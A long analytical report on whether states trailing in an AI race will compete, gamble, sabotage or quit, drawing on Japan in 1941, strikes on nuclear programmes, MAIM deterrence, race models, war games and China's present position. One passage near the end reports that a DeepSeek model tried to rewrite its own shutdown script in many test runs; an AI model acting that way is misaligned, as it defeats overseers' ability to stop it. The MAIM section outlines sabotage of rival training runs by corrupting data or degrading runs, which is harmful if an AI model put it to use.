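On 1 November 1941, Japanese ministers and military chiefs debated whether to avoid war and endure the hardship, go to war at once, or prepare for war while continuing to negotiate. The finance minister, Okinori Kaya, and the foreign minister, Shigenori Tōgō, doubted that the United States would attack if Japan waited. Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, answered that it would be easier to fight now than in three years. He had earlier compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation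 but might die from one. The group chose the third course, with a deadline at the end of the month.

On 5 November the officials responsible for the war economy told the emperor that Japan had 8.4 million kilolitres of oil. They expected that even if Japan captured the Dutch fields, only 150,000 kilolitres would remain above the emergency reserve after two years of war, enough for about 11 days.

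Japan had no plan to defeat the United States outright. Its leaders hoped that Germany would beat Britain and that the Americans would tire of the war and negotiate. A government research institute had concluded in August 1941 that Japan would lose a long war. On 26 November the United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China and Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, along with British and American territories in Asia, on 7 and 8 December.

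Japan still had a powerful fleet, but the fleet would soon lose much of its relative strength. Fearon's model predicts a preventive attack in this situation. Japan would have survived as a state if it had given in, but it would have had to withdraw from China. Hideki Tōjō, who became prime minister in October, had argued that withdrawal would waste the army's sacrifices and endanger Japan's control of Manchuria and Korea. The army also had its own standing to protect, so the leaders' interests did not fully match the country's.

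Japan's gamble turned a limited defeat into a total one. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) attributes the Pacific War to a commitment problem. He argues that such wars are unusually long and deadly because the attacker needs a very large victory to prevent its decline. The victim may also conclude that the attacker is aggressive by nature and refuse any peace that leaves its government in place. The United States demanded unconditional surrender and occupied Japan until 1952.

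### Why did only Japan attack?

Japan could not match American shipbuilding, and it knew roughly when it expected to run out of oil. The Soviet Union had a way to catch up on the atomic bomb and a way to counter the Strategic Defense Initiative, and it could live with losing the race to the Moon. These cases suggest that a trailing state becomes most dangerous when it sees a deadline approaching and has no safer way to protect what it values.

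Four cases are too few to establish that, and three of them involve the same state. Soviet caution may have had more to do with memories of the Second World War, or with nuclear weapons, than with being behind. Historians also write more about wars and crash programmes than about governments that quietly lost interest in a technology, so lists like this one probably understate how often states give up.

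None of these technologies gave the leader lasting supremacy. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, the Moon landing brought no military advantage, and SDI never became a working missile defense. No government has yet had to respond to a rival on the verge of a permanent and decisive lead.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes provide a larger set of cases, because many states have feared that a rival would get the bomb. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that were already under way. As of January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two in peacetime, both by Israel. The main attacks, including those since then, are as follows:

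| Attacker | Target | Date | Who was ahead in nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and its allies | German-controlled plant in Norway | 1942–44 | The Allies, though they did not know it at first |
| Iran | Iraq | 1980 | Neither had the bomb |
| Israel | Iraq | 1981 | Attacker |
| Iraq | Iran | From 1984 | Neither had the bomb |
| United States, once with Britain | Iraq | 1991, 1993, 1998 | Attacker |
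| Iraq | Israel | 1991 | Target |
| Israel | Syria | 2007 | Attacker |
| United States and Israel | Iran | 2025, 2026 | Attacker |

The attacker was usually a nuclear-armed state trying to stop a weaker state from getting nuclear weapons. A state that trails in AI and attacks the leader would be doing the reverse. Iraq's attack on Israel is the only one in the table by a clearly trailing state, and its missiles landed far from their target, the Dimona reactor.

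States considered many more attacks than they made. Fuhrmann mentions ten pairs of states in which one seriously considered attacking the other, or had officials who urged it, but did not go ahead. In six of them, the potential attacker was ahead. For example, the United States considered striking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, and the Soviet Union considered striking China in 1969. In the other four, the potential attacker (Egypt, Libya, Pakistan or South Korea) was behind. So trailing states do consider attacking, but they rarely do it.

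Many states that left a rival's nuclear programme alone lacked the means to destroy it. Fuhrmann points out that weak states often cannot do so without help from allies. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, Libya wanted to retaliate against Israel's reactor at Dimona, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in joining it. China or the United States could trail in AI and still have the missiles, submarines and hackers to do serious damage, so the failures of weak states are a poor guide to what either would do.

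### The raids in Norway

The Allied campaign against Germany's heavy water supply in Norway is the closest match to a trailing state's attack on a leader. German scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in 1942 many Allied scientists feared that Germany was ahead. The German programme relied on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant. British commandos failed to reach the plant in November 1942, but Norwegian saboteurs damaged it in February 1943. An American bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany.

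The Allies combined sabotage with competition. While they were attacking the plant, the United States was spending about $2 billion on its own atomic bomb. Because the Allies were already at war with Germany, the raids carried little risk of escalation, unlike a peacetime attack on an AI rival.

### What makes an attack more likely?

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) tested several explanations for attacks on nuclear programs, using data on attacks that states made or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. An attack was more likely when the two states had fought each other before and when the target was highly authoritarian. An earlier version of the paper (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) reported that its findings contradict the idea that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers, since states accepted substantial consequences if they thought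 the threat was serious enough.

Individual decisions suggest that fear of retaliation does matter. Fuhrmann writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected serious military consequences. The statistical result also combines attacks with plans that leaders abandoned, and fear of retaliation may affect the final order to attack more than the planning. Most of the targets had no nuclear weapons, so the result is weak evidence about a conflict between the United States and China.

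Two other studies suggest when preventive conflict is most likely. *Unfair fights* (Schub, 2017) finds that it is more likely when one side starts out much more powerful than when the two are similar in strength. A cross-national analysis published by the Rising Powers Initiative finds that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to acquiring nuclear weapons and drops sharply once it has them. If AI followed the same pattern, the leader would be most at risk just before it reached a decisive advantage. But the leading states in AI already have nuclear weapons, which should reduce the risk at every stage.

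### Iran and the turn to covert attacks

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought a strike on Iran was less likely than news coverage suggested, because Iran had never fought a war directly with Israel or the United States and its nuclear facilities were too scattered to destroy easily. The first of these changed in 2024, when Israel and Iran fired missiles at each other. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States joined with strikes that included 14 "bunker buster" bombs.

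The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, cites reports that US military intelligence initially estimated the delay to an Iranian bomb at only a few months. The Pentagon later put it at up to two years. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

Counts that include covert action are much higher. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* identifies 70 operations against nuclear programmes between 1940 and 2023, including cyberattacks, sabotage and the killing of scientists. Fifteen took place in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. The upward trend is slight, and observers attribute much of the total to Israel. Secrecy makes any such count uncertain, since the most successful sabotage may look like an accident.

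Covert operations are more accessible to weaker states. Horschig lists North Korea among the main perpetrators, alongside Israel and Russia. In 2021 a group linked to North Korean intelligence broke into South Korea's nuclear research institute, and in 2022 Russian hackers targeted three American national laboratories. The hackers may have wanted to steal information or prepare to disrupt the sites later, and a victim that discovers a break-in may not be able to tell which.

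## What do AI race models and strategists predict for the trailing state?

Strategists who write about AI mostly debate whether a trailing state would attack the leader. Most formal models of the AI race are instead about how much safety each side gives up to win. Few writers in either group consider that the trailing state might stop competing. The others usually left out that option without having found a reason to reject it.

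### The case for sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues make the boldest prediction, that states will disable any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Their argument rests on five claims.

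They warn that a rival that lost control of a superintelligent system could harm everyone, and that a rival that kept control could use it to invent weapons faster than anyone else. With "subnuclear dominance", for example from a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure, the leader could coerce other countries but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would not have to fear their nuclear weapons either. A nuclear-armed trailing state could probably tolerate subnuclear dominance, despite the coercion, so the case for a desperate attack depends mainly on the fear of a strategic monopoly.

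They then assume that a state in this danger would act rather than submit. As precedents they cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, so these are precedents only for considering prevention.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think sabotage would be fairly easy. Spies could read developers' messages. Insiders or hackers could corrupt the training data or quietly degrade a training run, and the victim might not notice because training results are hard to predict. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable cooling systems or nearby power plants, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

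They also think the leader could not protect itself. No defence can currently stop hypersonic missiles from reaching a data centre above ground. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it, and a rival could attack it during construction.

Finally, they expect the leader to foresee all this and hold back. The resulting stalemate would delay superintelligence while states work out how to inspect each other's projects.

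If each of the five claims had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The last claim is the most dangerous to get wrong, because a leader that did not believe the threat would carry on, and the trailing state would have to attack or back down. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads the argument as a forecast that countries will actually use force against rivals that race to superintelligence. But if deterrence works, nobody has to attack, so a few years without an attack would not refute the theory, and whether the leader slows down is a better test.

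The trailing state might also gamble. Hendrycks and colleagues write that some states might risk "omnicide", the death of everyone, if the alternative is losing. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead only because the calculated risk was lower.

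The threat of sabotage applies to these gambles too. In a MAIM standoff, any state may disable a project it considers too dangerous, so a trailing state that took a reckless shortcut would give the leader a reason to attack first.

### Would the threat be credible?

The most detailed objections come from researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr restates the criticisms he made earlier with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They think the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

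The original proposal partly answers this. Cyberattacks might spoil the few training runs that mattered, so an attacker would not need to destroy every data centre. But the proposal relies on both sabotage and deterrence, which are hard to combine. Sabotage works best when the victim mistakes it for bad luck, but the victim has to know what its rival can do in order to be deterred.

Mazarr's objection about timing is harder to answer. AI development has no obvious point at which a rival becomes dangerous enough to attack, and intelligence about its progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in a given month that the rival is about to make a decisive breakthrough. The trailing state's spies raise the alarm in 90 percent of the months when a breakthrough is imminent and in 20 percent of the months when it is not. Only one alarm in three would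 then be correct, and a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a project that posed no immediate danger.

Waiting for better evidence is risky because, as Mazarr points out, a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then block an attack. The trailing state would therefore have to strike early, when it knew least. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near-paranoid intensity.

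Hendrycks and colleagues suggest dealing with this uncertainty through inspections. AI systems could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with agreed limits, without revealing secrets. That could work if the leader agreed, but a leader trying to win outright would have good reason to refuse. Sarah Kreps suggests nearly the opposite remedy in "Racing Toward Clarity", a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that developing AGI faster could make the strategic balance more stable.

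Mazarr also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because either side could retaliate after being attacked, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side threatens to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in effect that nuclear deterrence would still operate in the background, and that a clear ladder of escalation would keep attacks on AI projects from leading to war. But a government whose most valuable data centre had just been blown up might not respect that ladder.

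Much of this disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a scientific advance and a usable weapon. A trailing state would then never face a single last chance to act. This fits Fearon's model, where a state that declines a little each year can accept a worse bargain each year and never attacks. Mazarr accepts that one profound threshold would change this conclusion. Even gradual progress could look sudden from outside if the leader kept it secret and then revealed several years of it at once.

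### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways the race could lead to a preventive war and concluded that the probability of war is low. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

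The trailing state may be more likely to suffer a preventive attack than to launch one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows the technology works and may have new weapons to defend its lead, whereas a trailing state that attacks before anyone has AGI would risk war on the basis of a forecast. Past attacks on nuclear programmes fit this pattern, since most of the attackers were ahead of their targets.

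Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research:

- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well the available preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including demands that the rival might make once it is stronger

The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because the trailing state can then hope to catch up. Clark concludes that much depends on whether national leaders come to believe in AGI at all.

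In the passage that Clark quotes, states "might roll the iron dice" if they expect an irrevocable shift that would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war. It is hard to believe both that force would work and that it would not start a general war, because the attacks that would set the leading state back furthest are also the most likely to start one.

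Burdette and Demelash would reduce the danger further by dispersing, fortifying and duplicating data centres, so that AI infrastructure is harder to destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify theirs, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Fortification is the better policy if a trailing state would attack whenever it could, because it makes an attack less likely to succeed. But if the trailing state's ability to attack restrains the leader, fortification removes that restraint. A trailing state that saw the leader moving its data centres underground might also decide to strike before the work was finished.

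In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however the race turns out. It would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A trailing state could apply the same advice to itself. The approach resembles the Soviet answer to the Strategic Defense Initiative, when cheap countermeasures made it less important to keep up. A state that trusted its countermeasures would have less to fear from coming second, and so less need to gamble.

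### Cutting safety to catch up

The earliest formal models of the AI race focused on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that differ in capability and choose how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions, from 0 to 1, is also the probability that its AI is safe rather than disastrous. At a level of 0.4, the AI has a 40 percent chance of being safe.

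Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the laggard is 0.2 behind. The laggard values winning safely at 1, a safe victory by the leader at 0.5, and a disaster at 0. If the leader chooses precautions of 0.8, meaning a 0.8 chance of avoiding disaster, the laggard can expect 0.4 from letting it win (0.8 × 0.5). The laggard could instead win by keeping its own precautions just below 0.6, which is worth almost 0.6, so it cuts safety and overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its precautions to 0.4. The laggard could then win only with precautions below 0.2, which would be worth no more to it than the 0.2 it can expect from conceding (0.4 × 0.5).

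In general, the leader's precautions equal the gap in capability divided by the laggard's enmity, which is how much worse the laggard finds a safe victory by the leader than one of its own. Precautions cannot exceed 1. The chance of disaster is then as follows:

| Gap in capability | If the leader's safe victory is worth half as much to the laggard as its own | If it is worth nothing to the laggard |
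|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

The laggard never wins in this example, but its willingness to cut safety forces the leader to cut safety too. The danger is greatest when the race is close. As the gap grows, winning would require the laggard to take such large risks that it prefers to let the leader win safely. The last column would be the same if the laggard preferred a disaster to a rival's victory, because it can't cut safety any further once it has given up all its precautions.

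This prediction is closer to discouragement than to desperation, but it partly reflects the model's rules. Unlike in Liu's model, the laggard cannot take a small chance on a big leap, so no gamble could work when the gap is wide. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on openness. In 2022, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also studied the temptation to cut safety when behind, but in races between states.

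### Racing because the rival will race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the 2016 model leaves out why the players invest as they do. In their own basic model, two identical countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and a faster one that pays less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI.

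In a simplified version, coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Two countries are equally likely to come first if both accelerate or neither does, while a country that accelerates alone is sure to come first. If the winner has accelerated, both countries suffer an expected loss from the extra danger.

If both countries choose the baseline, each can expect a payoff of 60. A country that accelerates alone gets 100 minus its loss from the danger, so mutual restraint is stable if that loss is more than 40. But if one country accelerates, the other also does better by accelerating, however large the loss, because it faces the danger either way. Fear of a catastrophe therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. They argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint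 on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

Neither country in this model is behind when it chooses, so we can use the model to explain why two equal rivals might race, but not to predict whether a country a year behind would race harder or stop.

Tan's (2026) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* starts later, when the race is under way and each player has to decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes a penalty but also wins most or all of the prize if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer the same catastrophe.

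Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, and the follower gets no share of the prize. The payoffs depend on the size of the catastrophe:

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Expected payoff from deploying first | Expected payoff if the rival deploys first | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 70 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
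| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

Going first is better by 70 however large the catastrophe is, because the expected loss from the catastrophe is the same in both columns. Players may therefore deploy even when they expect a net loss from doing so. Tan calls the conditions where this happens the "suicide region" and shows that a worse catastrophe makes it larger.

This result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the player does not. If both held back, each would avoid the expected loss. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race has already begun, while Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose before it starts.

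The result also changes if the trailing player can get ahead only by skipping safety work. Suppose its system would be 60 percent likely to be safe, compared with 80 percent for the leader's. The loss from a catastrophe no longer cancels out, because the trailing player would make a catastrophe more likely by deploying. By Tan's formula, it should deploy if its loss from a catastrophe would be less than 250, or two and a half times the value of the prize, and otherwise let the leader go first.

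A penalty for losing the race weakens this restraint. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, the laggard deploys its less safe system when it expects to lose more than about 188 even if the leader's AI works as intended. A laggard convinced that its own system is safer also deploys. Tan calls the extra motive that comes from this belief the "saviour premium" and notes that it grows with the size of the feared catastrophe. A government that distrusts its rival's safety standards could therefore risk catastrophe while believing that it was protecting the world.

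Tan suggests sharing the prize and making the first player liable for unsafe deployment. In the example with equally safe systems, neither player gains by going first if the follower receives at least 44 percent of the prize. But the follower has no other way to protect itself. It cannot sabotage the leader beforehand, and it cannot negotiate afterwards because the game ends as soon as someone deploys.

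### Models that include sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes attacks in its sequence of games between the United States and China. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. Suppose, for example, that both economies grow by 4 percent a year if neither country sabotages the other and by 2 percent if both do. If only one does, it grows by 5 percent and its victim by 1 percent. Each country then prefers sabotage whatever the other does, so both grow by 2 percent.

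Root adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that result from AGI breakthroughs. He finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition can help players cooperate by letting each punish the other's bad behaviour in the next round. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

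In the opening game, both sides attack because each gains by attacking, whether it is ahead or behind, so the game doesn't support the idea that desperation causes sabotage. In Gürtler and Münster's contest, by contrast, a player's willingness to sabotage depends on the size of the gap.

The models differ so much in what they allow that their predictions are hard to compare:

| Model | What a player can choose | What it leaves out |
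|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up | Cutting effort, sabotage |
| Abraham and colleagues | Baseline or accelerated development | Dropping out, sabotage |
| Tan | When to deploy | Sabotage, and any response once a rival has deployed |
| Root's opening game | Cooperation or sabotage | Dropping out, risky research |
| Liu | Safe research, risky research or dropping out | Sabotage |

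None of these models lets a laggard choose between quitting, gambling and sabotage. A race model may predict recklessness only because cutting safety is the players' only way to compete in it. Liu's model, which is not about AI, comes closest to testing whether falling behind leads to discouragement or desperation. In it, the laggard gambles for a while and then quits.

### What people do in war games

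War games give players a wider choice. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of a world disrupted by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the center's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants face an acute crisis for American security or the economy and discuss what it means with someone who plays the president's national security adviser.

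In a scenario called Two Moonshots, participants who believed in a large first-mover advantage urged more aggressive responses. This supports, but does not prove, Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about AGI matter more than the technology itself. People who already favoured an aggressive policy may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage.

RAND has also written scenarios called Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise, which Rich Girven mentions in an account of the series. Cyber Surprise is more relevant to a trailing state because China has an advantage over the United States in it, so American participants must think as the laggard, which few of them will have had to do before.

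In Intelligence Rising, another game, players act as governments and AI companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. The moderator's judgement implies that a leader can make an attack more likely by trying to hold its rival back, but it is better evidence of what the moderator believed than of what a Chinese government would do.

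These games probably understate how often states give up. A scenario that opens with an emergency meeting encourages participants to propose a response, and few will recommend doing nothing. Players also don't face the consequences of their decisions, including retaliation. The games are more useful for finding options that a formal model has missed than for estimating how likely a government is to choose them.

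### Could the leader make losing less frightening?

A trailing state has less reason to gamble or attack if it expects to survive defeat. Its worst fear is what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which the leader uses a decisive advantage to destroy it as an independent country. They warn that a state with this fear might risk nuclear war to stop the leader. It might also develop and deploy AI more recklessly. A credible promise of restraint from the leader could therefore reduce both dangers.

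Such a promise can prevent an attack without being fully convincing. Suppose a trailing state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and a 60 percent chance that the leader would then trample it, in which case it would lose 1,000. Its expected loss is 300, so an attack that removed the danger at a loss of 250 would be worthwhile. If the leader's conduct lowered the 60 percent to 40, the expected loss would fall to 200 and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

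If the trailing state were certain that the leader would gain a decisive advantage, the leader would have to bring the chance of trampling below 25 percent. This is why Patell and Guest are more hopeful about restraint while the outcome is still uncertain. The leader should therefore start reassuring the trailing state early, when it may see little need to do so.

Mazarr suggests that the United States and China could formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States could also be more open about its plans and refrain from using new AI capabilities to subjugate other countries. Such restraint would be stronger evidence of its intentions than a promise, because the United States would be giving up something it could have had.

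The leader's promise would be easier to believe if the trailing state could still punish a breach. The leader could, for example, agree not to build defences that would stop the trailing state's nuclear missiles or systems that would track its submarines. The trailing state could then lose the AI race and still keep the weapons that guarantee its survival. Verification would be harder than under the 1972 treaty on missile defences, because inspectors can count interceptors and radars much more easily than they can find out what a secret AI system can do.

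## How are states that trail in AI behaving now?

China, the main trailing state, is still competing hard with the United States. Its companies keep releasing models months behind the best American ones, and its government is spreading AI through the economy while tightening control over who else gets the technology. Russia and Europe are much further behind and aren't serious contenders for first place.

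### How far behind is China?

In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged the Chinese company DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). Three months later the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat some leading American models on public tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

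Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), was more doubtful and pointed to a joint British and American test of hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the test, which included turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

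The "gap" between American and Chinese AI can mean how long ago American models reached a Chinese model's level, or how long Chinese companies would need to match an American model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated both, using Kimi K3 for the first and Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic launched in April 2026, for the second.

| Measure | Estimate |
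|---|---|
| Time since American models reached Kimi K3's level, on an index weighted towards everyday coding and office tasks | 1.2–1.6 months |
| The same, on an index that allows for the difficulty of each test | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Time for Moonshot to match Mythos Preview, on its own trend | About 8.6 months |
| Time for China to match Mythos Preview, on the trend for its best models | About 11 months |

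A government deciding whether to stay in the race should care more about the last two rows, because they concern the time it still needs. The second index comes from the research group Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average.

Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the first index. State media are more optimistic, with China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) putting the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the lowest on record.

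All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. scaling01 thinks the figures understate the American lead, partly because American companies were holding back their strongest models and partly because those companies have more and better chips, so they could run more copies of a model at higher speed.

### The shortage of computing power

Chinese companies have got around American limits on chip exports by renting computing power in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to Kimi K3. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this practice. Anyone supplying American chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

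The Taiwanese reporter 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, writes that unnamed insiders told Reuters that Moonshot could take a year or more between major models, up from about six months, if it lost all its foreign computing power. The insiders said Chinese data centres could not replace that capacity.

A longer interval between models would widen the gap even if each new model were no further behind at release than the last. Suppose Moonshot's models are always five months behind American ones on the day they appear, and American progress is steady. The gap would grow to 11 months before the next model arrives if releases are six months apart, and to 17 months if they are 12 months apart. Other Chinese companies could release models during some of that time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a rotating cast of dozens of strong developers,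 and this is one advantage of having one.

These companies have kept going despite the shortage. 陳 reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia computing power in Indonesia, but has rented more in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. Its competitor Z.ai missed its November date for a model of about 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Z.ai released a smaller model instead and said a new design made up much of the difference.

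The Chinese government is also investing for the long run. In 2024 it set up a third national semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that the new Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, is the first since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. Money is still a weakness for China. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, about half of all AI investment worldwide.

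### Has China changed its goal?

Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the files that let anyone with enough computing power download, run and modify a model. Even in a race for a decisive advantage, sharing this technology with the rival gives up little, because the rival already has something better. Companies that are behind can also use free models to win customers who would otherwise pay an American company. DW (2026) describes the Chinese approach as building many open models on technology that is "good enough".

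Openness also gives China influence that does not depend on coming first. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping promoted a new world AI organisation with 29 founding members, aimed mainly at developing countries. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that the heads of Chinese AI companies said they faced no government pressure to close their models.

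They may have been too confident. Earlier that month, officials worried about American models such as Mythos had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release their models openly. An opinion column, The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow, though it is not doing so.

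*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes China's policy on open-weight models as still undecided. Webster points out that Xi, in his Shanghai speech, called for openness and then, in his next point, for security and control. The Chinese government may therefore favour openness only while Chinese models are second best. If one of them took the lead, or became dangerous enough, the government would have more reason to keep it in China.

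Open release also creates safety risks. When the research organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model, it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of runs without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them. People who download the weights do not get those filters. About a week later, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval before it releases a model's weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). A desperate laggard would probably not add such a step, although the policy is DeepSeek's own and the company could change it.

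### Copying, smuggling and Taiwan

Some Chinese conduct is more aggressive, but little of it would set an American project back.

Companies can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Anthropic said in September that it suspected nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models were part of such efforts, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. In July, Moonshot had denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and had credited its own design. 陳 reports that distillation from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models has since become harder, and that Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes. scaling01 observes that Chinese models have improved unusually fast since the autumn of 2025, but lists several possible reasons besides distillation, including that it is easier to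 follow an approach someone else has already found.

Smugglers have also moved restricted chips to China. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The following month an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Smugglers can act for profit, and Ding was also building his own company in China, so neither case shows that Beijing ordered the crimes. Chip smuggling and trade secret theft are ways to catch up without damaging the leader's work.

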